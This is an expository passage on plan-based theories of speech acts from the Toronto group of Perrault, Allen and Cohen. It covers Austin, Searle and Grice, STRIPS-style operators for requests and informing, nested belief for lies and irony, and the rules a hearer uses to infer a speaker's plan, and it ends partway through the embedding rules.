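# Indirect Requests, Lies and Irony in Plan-Based Theories of Speech Acts

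## Speech acts, speaker meaning and planning

Plan-based theories of speech acts treat an utterance as a step in the speaker's plan, and hold that the hearer understands the utterance by inferring that plan. A speech act is something a person does in saying something, such as requesting, informing or promising. The idea of a speech act comes from philosophy, and the idea of a plan comes from artificial intelligence programs that solve problems by putting actions in order. The theories are most useful when the words alone do not show what the speaker is doing.

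"Do you know the secret?" can be a question, a request or an offer, and Perrault and Allen's *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980) works through it in detail. The speaker, S, may only want the hearer, H, to answer yes or no. S may also be asking H to tell the secret, in which case a bare "yes" is an odd reply. Perrault and Allen mention a third use, in which both S and H know that S already has the secret and S is offering to tell it. Similarly, a parent leaving a child at a railway station may ask "Do you know when the train leaves?" and expect only a reassuring "yes", while a passenger who asks a clerk the same question wants the time.

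A theory has to explain how H gets from one form of words to the right act. It also has to explain why H may tell the secret in either case. If S asked a plain question, H may guess that S would like to hear the secret and tell it to be helpful. If S made a request, H tells it because S meant H to see that S wanted it told. The two cases differ in what S intended H to recognize.

Lies and ironic remarks raise the same problem. Suppose S says "The train is on time" while believing that it is an hour late. If S hopes that H will believe the remark, S is lying. If both can see an empty track and S expects H to recognize that S does not believe the remark, S is being ironic. The sentence and the disbelief are the same in both cases, so again only S's intentions can distinguish them.

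Ray Perrault, James Allen and Philip Cohen developed this approach in the computer science department of the University of Toronto in the second half of the 1970s. They published a joint outline, *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence*, in 1978, by which time Cohen had moved to the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman in Massachusetts. Cohen and Perrault then covered direct requests and statements in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* (1979), crediting earlier work by Bruce and Schmidt for the basic idea, and the 1980 paper added indirect ones. The group also wrote programs, including OSCAR, which planned what a speaker should say, and one by Allen that acted as a railway station information clerk and worked out what passengers wanted.

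### Acts performed in speaking

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, in *How To Do Things with Words* (1962), distinguished three acts that a person can perform with one utterance. The locutionary act is uttering certain words with a certain sense and reference. The illocutionary act is what the person does in saying them, such as asking, warning or ordering. The perlocutionary act is what the person brings about by saying them, such as persuading or alarming someone. In one of Austin's examples, a man says "Shoot her!" to another. He performs a locutionary act by saying the words with their meaning, an illocutionary act by urging or ordering the other man to shoot, and a perlocutionary act if he persuades him.

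Austin separated the illocutionary act from the words because someone can understand a sentence perfectly and still not know its force. A person who hears "It is going to charge" may know what the speaker is talking about but be unsure whether the remark was a warning. Austin distinguished illocutionary from perlocutionary acts by pointing out that a speaker can say "I warn you that..." but cannot in the same way say "I convince you that...". For Cohen and Perrault, the difference is one of control, since a speaker can make an assertion and have it recognized as one but cannot control whether the audience believes it. In plan-based work, "speech act" means the illocutionary act alone.

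Austin also held that an illocutionary act is conventional, "an act done as conforming to a convention". Bach and Harnish, in *Linguistic Communication and Speech Acts* (1979), accepted this for acts such as christening and acquitting but rejected it for ordinary communication. "I'm going to pay you back for that" can be a promise or a threat, and on their view H works out which it is by inferring S's intention. The Toronto group's theory rests on the same view.

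John Searle, in a book of 1969, tried to state what it takes to perform each kind of act successfully. As Cohen and Perrault report them, these are the conditions for S to request that H do an action A:

- **Normal input and output:** H can hear, and S can speak and is neither joking nor acting.
- **Propositional content:** S speaks of a future act of H.
- **Preparatory:** H is able to do A, S believes that H is able to do it, and it is not obvious to both of them that H will do it anyway.
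- **Sincerity:** S wants H to do A.
- **Essential:** S's utterance is an attempt to get H to do A.
- **Force** (Cohen and Perrault's name for it): S intends H to recognize that S is making this attempt.

For an assertion, the sincerity condition requires S to believe what S asserts, and both the liar and the ironist break it.

The list of conditions suggests how indirect requests work. "Can you pass the salt?" is a question about H's ability, which is one of the preparatory conditions. So is "Do you know the secret?", since H cannot tell a secret without knowing it. But the list does not by itself explain how H infers a request from a question about one of the conditions. Cohen and Perrault also objected that Searle gave no reason to think the definitions adequate, and they thought some of the conditions were not really about language. Searle had conceded this for the requirement that H should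 not obviously be about to do A anyway, since people likewise don't walk across a room to open a door that someone else is already opening.

### Speaker meaning

The requirement that H recognize S's intention comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) asked what it is for a person to mean something by a remark or gesture, as opposed to the way spots mean measles. He reached his answer through failed attempts.

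Speaker meaning requires more than intending to produce a belief. A man who leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect B has not told the detective anything. Intending the audience to notice that intention is still not enough. When Herod presents Salome with the head of St. John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this, but he lets her know it without telling her.

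Grice found the missing element by comparing a photograph with a drawing. If he shows Mr. X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs. X, it will make Mr. X suspicious whatever he thinks Grice is trying to do. A drawing of the same scene will do so only if Mr. X thinks Grice is trying to inform him and not just doodling. So, roughly, S means something by an utterance when S intends it to produce an effect in H by getting H to recognize that intention.

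Grice's analysis also covers attempts to get people to act. He imagines getting rid of a greedy man in his room by throwing a pound note out of the window. The man runs out after the money, but Grice has not meant anything by throwing it, because the trick does not depend on the man recognizing its purpose. If Grice had pointed to the door instead, he would have meant something, because he would have relied on the man recognizing that he was supposed to leave.

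Grice added two restrictions. First, the audience must have some control over the effect, so that recognizing the intention gives them a reason to produce it and does not merely cause it. If someone blushed automatically on recognizing that a certain grunt was a signal to blush, the grunt would still not mean anything. Second, if S gives H information in the hope that H will act on it, and the action depends on the information alone, then the action is not part of what S meant. This fits the example of the secret fairly well. An S who asks a plain question and privately hopes that a helpful H will go further has requested only an answer. Later philosophers, including Strawson and Schiffer, argued that Grice's formula still allows cases where S hides a further intention.

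Grice described what a speaker must intend, but he did not explain in any detail how the hearer could work out that intention, or why the speaker could count on the hearer to do so. The Toronto group turned to planning to explain both.

### Planning

A planning program starts from a description of the world, a goal and a stock of operators, and it searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. An operator is a description of a type of action. It lists the preconditions, which must hold for the action to succeed, and the effects, which hold afterwards. It may also have a body, which describes how the agent carries the action out. The Toronto group took the format from Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, a planning system from the research institute SRI. Perrault and Allen illustrate it with the act of putting one toy block on another:

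PUTON(a, b1, b2)
- Constraints: a is an agent; b1 and b2 are blocks
- Preconditions: CLEAR(b1) ∧ CLEAR(b2) ∧ W(a, PUTON(a, b1, b2))
- Effect: ON(b1, b2)

The last precondition reads "a wants to put b1 on b2".

The search runs backwards from the goal. Suppose an agent wants the red block on the blue one, but a green block is already there. The planner looks for an operator whose effect matches the goal and finds PUTON(a, red, blue). It then checks the preconditions and finds that the red block is clear but the blue one is not. CLEAR(blue) becomes a new goal, and the planner looks for an action that would achieve it, such as lifting off the green block. If the agent can do that immediately, the search stops. The agent then carries out the steps in the reverse of the order in which the planner found them, first lifting off the green block and then putting the red block on the blue one.

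All this assumes that an action changes only what its operator mentions, which logic does not guarantee. In Cohen and Perrault's example, telephoning someone does not alter the height of the Eiffel Tower, but a purely logical description would need an axiom saying so. Like most builders of planners, Cohen and Perrault assumed that such facts stay the same. They also left aside the facts that an action makes false. PUTON as written above has the same gap, because it does not include the fact that the blue block is no longer clear once the red one is on top.

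The "want" precondition is a formality when agents plan their own actions, but it matters when S's plan includes an action by H. H will not move the block without wanting to, so S has to make H want to, usually by speaking. Speech enters plans in this way, which led Cohen and Perrault to describe requests and statements as operators that affect people's beliefs rather than blocks.

An observer can also reason from an action to the plan behind it. If H watches S lift the green block off the blue one, H may suppose that S wants to put something on the blue one. Such inferences are not logically valid, since S may only have wanted the green block, but people make them constantly. Plan inference applies them to utterances.

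### Belief, want and knowledge

Two operators describe the beliefs and wants of S and H. B(X, P) means that agent X believes P, and W(X, P) means that X wants P to be true or, if P is an action, to be done. W does not distinguish wanting from intending. The group used only belief and want, leaving out obligations and feelings, so it could not yet account for promises.

Cohen and Perrault treat belief as more basic than knowledge because people act on what they take to be true, and because speaker and hearer may disagree. In their idealized logic of belief, agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs, never believe both P and ¬P, and, if they believe P, believe that they believe it. They call this "too strong" and say it should be weakened, and they found the logic of wanting even harder to work out.

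Perrault and Allen define three kinds of knowledge in terms of belief. **KNOW** is true belief:

KNOW(X, P) = P ∧ B(X, P)

A clerk knows that the train to Windsor is late if it is late and the clerk believes that it is. Many philosophers would also require the clerk to have good reasons for the belief, but this definition does not. By this definition, if S believes that the clerk knows the train is late, S must also believe that it is late. Someone who says "the clerk doesn't know that the train is late" normally takes it for granted that the train is late. Perrault and Allen therefore read the sentence as P ∧ ¬B(X, P), because a plain denial of the whole formula would also be true if the train were on time.

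**KNOWIF** is knowing whether something is so:

KNOWIF(X, P) = KNOW(X, P) ∨ KNOW(X, ¬P)

A passenger can have no idea whether the train is late and still believe that the clerk knows. Someone who was not in this state of mind would have little reason to ask a yes/no question.

**KNOWREF** is knowing what fits a description D, for example "x is the departure time of the train to Montreal":

KNOWREF(X, D(x)) = ∃y [∀z (D(z) ↔ z = y) ∧ B(X, ∀z (D(z) ↔ z = y))]

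In words, exactly one time y is the departure time, and X believes of y that it is the departure time. It matters that "∃y" is outside the belief. Cohen and Perrault illustrate this with departure gates. Almost anyone at a station believes that the train has a departure gate, B(X, ∃y GATE(y)). Only some people believe that a particular gate is the train's gate, ∃y B(X, GATE(y)), and those are the people to ask. A passenger can ask them without knowing which gate they have in mind.

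These definitions distinguish the two main readings of "Do you know the secret?" On the literal reading, S wants to know whether H knows the secret, KNOWIF(S, KNOWREF(H, SECRET(x))). On the other, S wants to know the secret, KNOWREF(S, SECRET(x)), and wants H to recognize this.

The operators can stand inside one another. Let P be "the train is on time". B(S, B(H, P)) means that S believes that H believes that the train is on time, and S can believe this while believing ¬P, which is how the notation represents a disagreement. A successful lie takes one level more:

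B(S, ¬P) ∧ B(S, B(H, B(S, P)))

After successfully lying that the train is on time (P), S believes that it is not, and believes that H believes that S believes that it is. After a successful ironic remark, the second belief would be B(S, B(H, B(S, ¬P))). Cohen and Perrault note that an H who sees through a lie needs four levels of nested belief, B(H, B(S, B(H, B(S, P)))), since H has to believe that S believes the lie has worked.

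When two people on a platform hear the same announcement, each believes it was made, believes that the other believes so, and so on indefinitely. This is called mutual belief, and it seems to pose a problem for speakers and programs, which can't store infinitely many separate beliefs. In his 1978 dissertation, Cohen solved this with a data structure that loops back on itself, so that a program can store the whole series in a finite space.

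## Requests and statements as steps in a plan

In 1979 Cohen and Perrault proposed writing speech acts as operators of the same kind as PUTON, so that a single planner could combine them with physical actions. Cohen had already argued in the dissertation *On Knowing What to Say* (1978) that the mechanisms for planning other actions can also be used to decide what to say.

Perrault and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which their program OSCAR plays S. S is outside a closed room, wants to be inside, and believes that H is in there. Working backwards from this goal, S finds that the door has to be open and that H could open it. H will open it only if H wants to, so S plans a request. If opening the door takes a key, and S believes that H doesn't know where the key is, S also plans a statement. The result is "Please open the door. The key is in the closet." If S had believed that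 H already wanted to open the door, the plan would have contained no request.

Cohen and Perrault called this a competence theory, by analogy with Chomsky's work on grammar. It describes the plans that could lie behind an utterance, but they did not claim that people's minds construct plans this way. They proposed a test for the theory. Given a set of beliefs and goals, the operators should generate plans for all the speech acts that a person could appropriately perform in that situation, and for no others. They judged what was appropriate by intuition, but still had to revise their definitions several times to meet the test.

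### Requesting

Cohen and Perrault list an operator's "want" precondition separately from its "can-do" preconditions, which make the action possible. CANDO(H, ACT) means that the can-do preconditions of ACT hold with H as its agent. Their first definition of a request, in the notation used so far, is:

REQUEST(S, H, ACT)
- Can-do preconditions: B(S, CANDO(H, ACT)) ∧ B(S, B(H, CANDO(H, ACT)))
- Want precondition: B(S, W(S, REQUEST(S, H, ACT)))
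- Effect: B(H, B(S, W(S, ACT)))

So S must believe that H can do the action and that H believes this too. Afterwards, H believes that S wants it done. The formula for a want starts with "S believes that S wants" because Cohen and Perrault left out goals that people don't know they have.

The can-do preconditions come from Searle's preparatory conditions. Searle also required that H be able to do the action, but Cohen and Perrault kept only the beliefs about H's ability, since S will plan the request in the same way whether or not S is right about it. The effect comes from Searle's essential condition, that the utterance is an attempt to get H to act.

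Most of Searle's other conditions do not appear in the definition because planning already accounts for them. Searle said that it should not be obvious that H will do the action anyway. If S believes that H already wants to do it, the want precondition of H's action holds and the plan does not need a request. Searle's sincerity condition, that S wants H to do the action, is the reason S plans the request. The content of a request is always a future act of H because S makes the request to bring about an act by H that is already in the plan. Cohen and Perrault postponed only the force condition, that H should recognize S's attempt to get H to act, until they had a better account of how hearers recognize plans.

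Cohen and Levesque (1988) later extended this approach in *Rational Interaction As The Basis For Communication*. They derived Searle's conditions on requesting from general principles of rational action and a theory of imperatives, without treating speech acts as basic.

### Informing, and the hearer's decision

The first definition of a statement is simpler:

INFORM(S, H, P)
- Can-do precondition: B(S, P)
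- Want precondition: B(S, W(S, INFORM(S, H, P)))
- Effect: B(H, B(S, P))

Here Searle's sincerity condition for statements, that S believes P, is a precondition, whereas his sincerity condition for requests was the reason for the act. Cohen and Perrault suspected that Searle had used one name for two different things. If statements worked like requests, their sincerity condition would be that S wants H to believe P. A speaker can be insincere in either respect. An ordinary liar wants H to believe P but does not believe it.

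After a REQUEST, H believes that S wants the door open, but H may not want to open it. After an INFORM, H believes that S believes P, but H may think S is wrong. Neither operator alone therefore achieves S's ultimate goal. Perrault and colleagues held that S can directly do no more than give H an accurate picture of what S believes and wants. This rule applies Austin's distinction between illocutionary and perlocutionary acts to the design of operators, and it sensibly counts a request that H refuses as a request.

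A plan with a gap in it is no use, however, so Cohen and Perrault added steps to represent the hearer's side:

CAUSE TO WANT(S, H, ACT)
- Precondition: B(H, B(S, W(S, ACT)))
- Effect: B(H, W(H, ACT))

DECIDE TO BELIEVE(H, S, P)
- Precondition: B(H, B(S, P))
- Effect: B(H, P)

They called the step for beliefs CONVINCE. Perrault and Allen later renamed it DECIDE TO BELIEVE, which makes clearer that the hearer makes the decision. Perrault and colleagues call such steps mediating acts.

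These definitions are very crude models of persuasion. They imply that H comes to want whatever S wants, and to believe whatever S believes, as soon as H finds out what that is. Cohen and Perrault admitted this and said that a better version would include S's reasons, the reasons for those reasons, and so on down to something H already accepts. They also noticed that, bizarrely, liars can be convinced by their own lies under these definitions. If S lies to H that P and H believes it, S then believes that H believes P, which is all S needs to decide to believe P.

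Still, it is useful to have the hearer's decision as a separate step. A teacher who asks a pupil for the date of a battle wants to know what the pupil thinks. Searle suggested that exam questions and real questions are different speech acts. Cohen and Perrault treat them as the same act in different plans, where the teacher's plan lacks the step in which the questioner decides to believe the answer.

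The mediating steps also led to the first revision of REQUEST. "Please open the door" and "I want you to open the door" can serve the same purpose. The second is an INFORM that S wants the door opened, and its effect, B(H, B(S, W(S, ACT))), is the same as that of a REQUEST. But only REQUEST had the precondition that H believes H can do the action. Cohen and Perrault therefore moved this precondition to CAUSE TO WANT, so that H must believe the action is possible before deciding to do it, however S has made the wish known.

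### Questions

If speech acts are actions and S can request any action, then S can request a speech act. Cohen and Perrault required the definitions of speech acts to allow this without special rules, a requirement they called compositional adequacy. Questions are the obvious test, since a question should be a request that H inform S of something.

The definitions above don't explain how a speaker can plan to ask a question. Suppose S wants to know where Mary is and believes that Joe knows. S needs Joe to perform an INFORM, but an INFORM must have a specific content, such as "Mary is in the garden", and S can't supply that without already knowing the answer. Perrault and colleagues found the same gap in every earlier account of asking that they had seen, including Searle's.

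Their solution was to describe Joe's act as it looks to someone who does not know the answer. For questions with "where", "when" or "what", the operator is INFORMREF, which uses a description D:

INFORMREF(S, H, D(x))
- Can-do precondition: ∃y B(S, (the x such that D(x)) = y)
- Effect: ∃y B(H, B(S, (the x such that D(x)) = y))

When S asks Joe where Mary is, Joe is the speaker of the INFORMREF and S is its hearer. The precondition is then that there is some place that Joe believes to be Mary's location. As with the departure gates, S can accept this without knowing which place it is. S can now plan for Joe to perform the INFORMREF, notice that Joe does not yet want to, and plan a REQUEST to make him want to, so the theory needs no separate operator for asking.

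For yes/no questions there is INFORMIF:

INFORMIF(S, H, P)
- Can-do precondition: B(S, P) ∨ B(S, ¬P)
- Effect: B(H, B(S, P)) ∨ B(H, B(S, ¬P))

In Cohen and Perrault's example, a caller believes that the person on the other end of the phone can see certain objects and therefore knows whether one is on top of another. Each of these operators also has the usual want precondition and its own version of DECIDE TO BELIEVE.

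Questions enter plans because some later step depends on the answer. Cohen used the same idea more than forty years later in the dialogue system Eva (Cohen and Galescu 2023). In one dialogue the user wants a vaccination, which is possible only if the pharmacy has vaccine. The system has no information about this but can assume that the pharmacy does, so it plans to ask the pharmacy. Eva also ties INFORMIF more closely to INFORM. The body of INFORMIF(S, H, P) is a choice between INFORM(S, H, P) and INFORM(S, H, ¬P), and the precondition that S knows whether P follows from the preconditions of those two acts. This seems an improvement, since telling someone whether the train is late is telling them either that it is or that it isn't.

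### Requests through a third person

A speaker can also ask one person to make a request of another. Suppose S wants to know where a key is, believes that Tom knows, and can reach Tom only through John. S says to John, "Ask Tom to tell me where the key is." This is a REQUEST to perform a REQUEST to perform an INFORMREF, and it exposed another fault in the definitions.

REQUEST still had the precondition that its speaker believes the hearer can do the action. John is the speaker of the request to Tom, so S could not plan that request without first believing that John believes that Tom knows where the key is. This requirement is too strong, because S should be able to send John to Tom without knowing what John believes about Tom.

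Cohen and Perrault changed the precondition from B(S, CANDO(H, ACT)) to plain CANDO(H, ACT). Planners check it against their own beliefs, whoever is speaking. In an ordinary request the planner is the speaker, so the change makes no difference. When John relays the request, S now has to believe only that Tom knows where the key is.

One difficulty remained, because CAUSE TO WANT requires John to believe that he can carry out the request, and hence that Tom knows where the key is. Cohen and Perrault addressed this with what they called side effects. A hearer who recognizes a request may also conclude that the speaker thinks the preconditions hold, and speakers count on this. S's request therefore gives John the belief he needs, and John's request passes it on to Tom, and so on through any number of people. But if Tom does not know where the key is, he will not learn it from John's evident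 confidence that he does.

From this case Cohen and Perrault drew the point of view principle: no can-do precondition or effect of a speech act should begin with "the speaker believes". For INFORM, this changes the precondition from B(S, P) to P itself. S can then plan to have a child tell someone that the key is in the closet, without having to believe beforehand that the child thinks so. But informing now requires P to be true, which causes trouble when speakers say what is false. INFORMREF and INFORMIF keep the speaker's belief, since their preconditions begin with "∃" and "∨" and so do not break the rule. They should keep it, because there is no point in sending someone to tell H whether the train is late unless the messenger knows.

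### Bodies and surface acts

The 1979 definitions did not connect speech acts with particular forms of words. They also treated "I want you to open the door" too much like a request. A speaker who says this can later claim to have been only describing a wish, but a speaker who says "Please open the door" can't back out in a similar way. The operators gave both utterances the same effect, so they could not account for this difference.

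Perrault and Allen's 1980 revision gave each speech act a body, a state that S has to bring about in H, namely H's recognition of what S wants. The body of PUTON, by comparison, would describe how to move a block. In the revised operators below, ACT is always an action by H.

| Operator | Precondition | Body | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| REQUEST(S, H, ACT) | W(S, ACT) | B(H, W(S, ACT)) | W(H, ACT) |
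| INFORM(S, H, P) | KNOW(S, P) | B(H, W(S, KNOW(H, P))) | KNOW(H, P) |
| INFORMIF(S, H, P) | KNOWIF(S, P) | B(H, W(S, KNOWIF(H, P))) | KNOWIF(H, P) |
| INFORMREF(S, H, D(x)) | KNOWREF(S, D(x)) | B(H, W(S, KNOWREF(H, D(x)))) | KNOWREF(H, D(x)) |

The three informing operators also have the want precondition. To request an action, S gets H to believe that S wants it done, and relies on H to decide to do it. To inform H of P, S gets H to believe that S wants H to know P, and relies on H to decide to believe P. The precondition of DECIDE TO BELIEVE therefore changes from "H believes that S believes P" to "H believes that S wants H to know P", or B(H, W(S, KNOW(H, P))).

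Perrault and Allen then added two surface acts, which correspond to the grammatical form of the sentence. (The "S." in their names stands for "surface", not for the speaker.)

S.REQUEST(S, H, ACT)
- Effect: B(H, W(S, ACT))

S.INFORM(S, H, P)
- Effect: B(H, W(S, KNOW(H, P)))

A speaker performs the surface act S.INFORM by uttering an indicative sentence, and the surface act S.REQUEST by uttering an imperative sentence or, if the requested action is to inform, a question. Surface acts have no preconditions and serve only to signal the speaker's immediate intention. Allen and Perrault's *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts* describes the resulting theory as having two sets of operators, one for the forms of utterances and one for the speaker's intent regardless of form, with the speaker performing acts of intent by performing surface acts.

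The effect of S.REQUEST is the same formula as the body of REQUEST, so an imperative such as "Please open the door" carries out the body directly and is a standard way to make a request. Indirect requests are possible because anything else that gets H to recognize that S wants the action done also carries out the body. "I want you to open the door" is an S.INFORM, and its direct effect is only that H believes that S wants H to know about the wish. H has to infer from this that S wants the door opened, and S can deny having meant H to make that inference.

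The revision made the effect of a REQUEST depend on H. In 1979 a REQUEST achieved its effect as soon as H understood it, but now the effect is that H wants to do the action. Perrault and Allen allow for refusals, because in their account performing a speech act depends on what S intends H to recognize and not on whether H complies. This fits badly with an axiom in the same paper that all agents believe that actions achieve their effects. Eva avoids the problem because Cohen and Galescu treat an operator's effect as what the agent wants to achieve, and the system does not conclude that it has come about. The revision also makes exam questions harder to describe, because a pupil's INFORMREF now has the effect that the teacher knows the answer, which is not what the teacher is asking for. Cohen and Perrault had foreseen this and warned that building the hearer's acceptance into INFORM would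 require new operators for teachers' questions.

### A traveller asks for a departure time

Suppose S is at a station and wants to catch the train to Montreal. S has to be on the platform before the train leaves, so S needs to know when it leaves. H is the clerk at the information desk, and D(x) means "x is the departure time of the train to Montreal". With the 1980 operators, the planner works backwards from the goal as follows.

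1. The goal is KNOWREF(S, D(x)), that S knows the departure time.
2. INFORMREF(H, S, D(x)) has this effect. H is the speaker of this act and S the hearer, so S is planning an action for someone else.
3. That act has two preconditions. KNOWREF(H, D(x)) holds as far as S is concerned, because clerks know the timetable. W(H, INFORMREF(H, S, D(x))) does not, because H has no idea yet that S wants the time. It becomes a new goal.
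4. REQUEST(S, H, INFORMREF(H, S, D(x))) has the effect that H wants to tell S the time. Its precondition is that S wants H to do so, and this has been true since step 2.
5. To carry out the request, S must achieve its body, B(H, W(S, INFORMREF(H, S, D(x)))).
6. S.REQUEST(S, H, INFORMREF(H, S, D(x))) has exactly this effect and no preconditions, so the search stops.

The surface act in step 6 is a request for an act of informing, so it takes the form of a question: "When does the train to Montreal leave?"

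S can carry out only that last step. After hearing the question, H believes that S wants to know the departure time, and CAUSE TO WANT stands for H's decision to give it. When H says "At 6:15", S believes that H wants S to know that the train leaves then, and DECIDE TO BELIEVE stands for S's decision to accept this. But H might be too busy to answer, and S might reject the answer after noticing that H was reading last year's timetable.

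A small change in S's beliefs produces a different utterance. Suppose there is no information desk, and H is a man in uniform who may or may not work for the railway. S now doesn't know whether the precondition KNOWREF(H, D(x)) holds. Under one of Cohen and Perrault's planning rules, a planner who needs to know whether something is true can make finding out a goal. The new goal, KNOWIF(S, KNOWREF(H, D(x))), leads by the same kind of steps to S.REQUEST(S, H, INFORMIF(H, S, KNOWREF(H, D(x)))), or "Do you know when the train to Montreal leaves?" S means this literally, as a yes/no question about what H knows. But H can work out that S is asking only in order to learn the departure time.

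## Working out a speaker's plan from an utterance

The man in uniform has to do the traveller's planning in reverse, starting from the sentence and working back to the goal. Perrault and Allen based their account of how hearers do this on five hypotheses, which they thought had support quite apart from indirect speech acts:

1. Language users are rational agents who pursue goals, and some of these goals are to change what other people believe and want.
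2. Rational agents can often identify what other people are doing and what they are trying to achieve. Being helpful consists largely in adopting someone else's goal and trying to achieve it.
3. To perform a speech act successfully, S must intend H to recognize S's intention to achieve the effects of the act, and must think it likely that H will be able to.
4. Language users know these things about one another, and know that others know them. S may therefore intend H to infer S's goals as well as to recognize S's action.
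5. S can perform one speech act by performing another. To do so, S must intend H to recognize the act that S performs directly, and also to recognize that S means H's cooperation to bring about the effects of the other act. S must also think it likely that H can recognize all this.

The third hypothesis repeats what Grice and Searle had required, and the fifth follows from the others. It requires S to expect cooperation, but H does not have to cooperate. A clerk who does not intend to look up the departure time can still tell that S is asking for it, because the clerk knows what S would expect a helpful clerk to do.

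### The plan inference rules

A planner who wants Y will plausibly want X, if X is a means to Y. Perrault and Allen wrote such steps as plan construction rules and then reversed each one to get a plan inference rule. If H sees that S wants X, H may suppose that S wants Y:

- Construction: W(S, Y) → W(S, X)
- Inference: B(H, W(S, X)) → B(H, W(S, Y))

The arrow marks a plausible step and not a logically valid one. There are six inference rules.

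| Rule | H believes that S wants | H may infer that S wants | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action–effect | an action | its effect | S wants H to say when the train leaves, so S wants to know when it leaves |
| Precondition–action | a precondition of an action | the action | S wants to know the gate, so S wants to board the train |
| Body–action | the body of an action, or part of it | the action | S wants H to recognize that S wants the door open, so S wants to request that H open it |
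| Know-positive | to know whether P | P | S wants to know whether there are seats left, so S wants there to be some |
| Know-negative | to know whether P | ¬P | S wants to know whether the train is full, so S wants it not to be |
| Want | someone to want to do an action | that person to do it | S wants H to want to open the door, so S wants H to open it |

Both rules about knowing whether come from the construction rule that someone who wants P will plausibly want to know whether P is true. KNOWIF(S, P) and KNOWIF(S, ¬P) are the same condition, so the hearer can't tell from S's wish to know which answer S hopes for. A traveller who asks whether the train is full probably hopes that it isn't, but a journalist writing about overcrowding may hope that it is. The want rule is the precondition–action rule applied to the want precondition.

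H can chain the rules together. A clerk who hears "When does the train to Montreal leave?" may reason that S wants the clerk to say when it leaves, so S wants to know the departure time, so S wants to board the train, so S wants to be in Montreal. Any of these steps could be wrong. For example, S may be seeing off a friend.

### Choosing among possible plans

Because several rules usually apply at once, H soon has more possible plans than are worth considering. Perrault and Allen therefore let the rules generate plans freely and rated the plans with a separate set of heuristics.

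H starts from S's observed action and a set of expectations, possibly empty, which are goals that H thinks S may have. H then builds partial plans, each with two parts. H develops one part, the "alternative", from the observed action using the inference rules, and the other, the "expectation", from an expected goal using the construction rules. If the two parts meet, H has a plan that connects S's action to a goal H thought S might have. For the question about the Montreal train, the alternative soon includes the goal of knowing the departure time. The expectation that S wants to board a train leads to the same goal, because S has to know when the train leaves to catch it.

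At each point H can take several steps, such as applying another rule or joining two parts, and tries the one with the highest rating first. If H can draw several incompatible conclusions from one point, H divides the rating among them. This always happens with the know-positive and know-negative rules.

Three heuristics lower a plan's rating regardless of the conversation's topic. The first applies when a plan includes an action that someone is carrying out but whose preconditions are false. If H sees S getting on a train at gate 7, H may suppose that S is boarding the Windsor train, but this is unlikely if the Windsor train is at gate 8. S could have gone to the wrong gate, so H must also consider what S believes about the gates.

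The second heuristic lowers the rating of a plan that depends on a future action by someone who can't do it. Suppose S runs up and says "My friend is still buying a ticket." This may well be a request to hold the train if S says it to the conductor, but probably not if S says it to a man selling newspapers, who can't hold the train. Perrault and Allen count people as able to do an action if its preconditions already hold, the rest of the plan will bring them about, or one further action would. By this definition, a newspaper seller who could call the conductor over might be able to hold the train.

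The third lowers a plan's rating if the effects of a future action in it already hold or if the planner does not want them. If S and H both know that H knows the timetable, S is unlikely to be asking H whether H knows it. Perrault and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why "Can you pass the salt?" is not normally a question about H's ability. As an example of an unwanted effect, suppose S tells H about a meeting in Montreal this afternoon and then asks when the night train leaves. S probably does not plan to take the night train to the meeting, so H should look for another plan, such as S taking it home.

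H has to apply these heuristics to S's beliefs, as H understands them. For example, S probably has not requested that H open the door if H thinks S believes that H already wants to open it. The same is true if H thinks S believes that H believes the door is locked and the key is lost.

The effects of the heuristics add up, but Perrault and Allen say only whether each one raises or lowers a rating, not by how much. Their account therefore gives no definite answer when two heuristics conflict. They also expected hearers to need further heuristics specific to the subject of the conversation.

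People may consider fewer plans than the search does. *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue* (Blaylock 2001) describes experiments in which Schmidt and colleagues told people about a series of actions, sometimes pausing to ask what the actor was trying to do. The participants gave a single answer even when the evidence allowed several. If they lacked details, they gave a vague answer such as "John is getting something to eat", and they replaced it when a later action did not fit. This is a reason not to read the search as a description of how people infer plans, though it does not refute a competence theory.

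### Helping without a request

None of the rules so far requires S to have wanted H to draw the inference. Perrault and Allen illustrate this with a customer who asks a shop clerk "Where are the steaks?" and gets the reply "How many do you want?" The clerk must have inferred that the customer wants steaks and decided to get them. But the customer did not ask the clerk to do so, and may have intended to pick them up personally. Allen and Perrault add that the clerk might give the same reply even while knowing that the customer intended to pick them up.

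People also help each other without speaking, as when someone holds a door for a person carrying boxes. Perrault and Allen therefore insisted on explaining cooperation independently of speech acts. A theory that treated every helpful act as a response to a request would imply requests that nobody had made.

Blaylock uses the standard terms keyhole recognition and intended recognition. In keyhole recognition, a person does not know or does not care that someone else is working out their plan. In intended recognition, the person is trying to make the plan known. Perrault and Allen noted that earlier programs for inferring goals, including one by Schmidt and colleagues, assumed no interaction between the two parties, so those programs did keyhole recognition.

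In conversation, hearers infer some plans that speakers mean them to recognize and others that speakers don't. In one of Blaylock's examples, someone asks a robot "Do you have a watch?" If this person has just looked at a bare wrist, a good answer is "Yes, it's 4:30." If two friends are arguing about what kind of watches robots have, the right answer is "Yes, it's a Rolex." If the robot is trapped in a burning room with someone who is building an escape device out of duct tape and a pencil, it should just say "Yes." The robot has to infer a plan in each case, but only the first person clearly means the robot to recognize that the question is a request for something else.

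### The embedding rules

To represent what S meant H to notice, Perrault and Allen put one more layer around the inference rules. The first embedding rule, EI.1, turns any simple inference rule into a new one:

- Simple rule: B(H, W(S, X)) → B(H, W(S, Y))
- Embedded rule: B(H, W(S, B(H, W(S, X)))) → B(H, W(S, B(H, W(S, Y))))

The simple rule lets H infer "S wants Y" from "S wants X". The embedded rule lets H infer "S wants me to recognize that S wants Y" from "S wants me to recognize that S wants X". Allen and Perrault call these simple and augmented rules. For example, under the embedded version of the action–effect rule, if S wants H to recognize that S wants an action done, S plausibly also wants H to recognize that S wants its effects.

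The other two embedding rules deal with plans that S expects H to make. They start from the construction rules, because H is now the planner. EI.2 covers the case in which S wants H to want something:

- Construction rule: W(H, Y) → W(H, X)
- Embedded rule: B(H, W(S, W(H, Y))) → B(H, W(S, W(H, X)))

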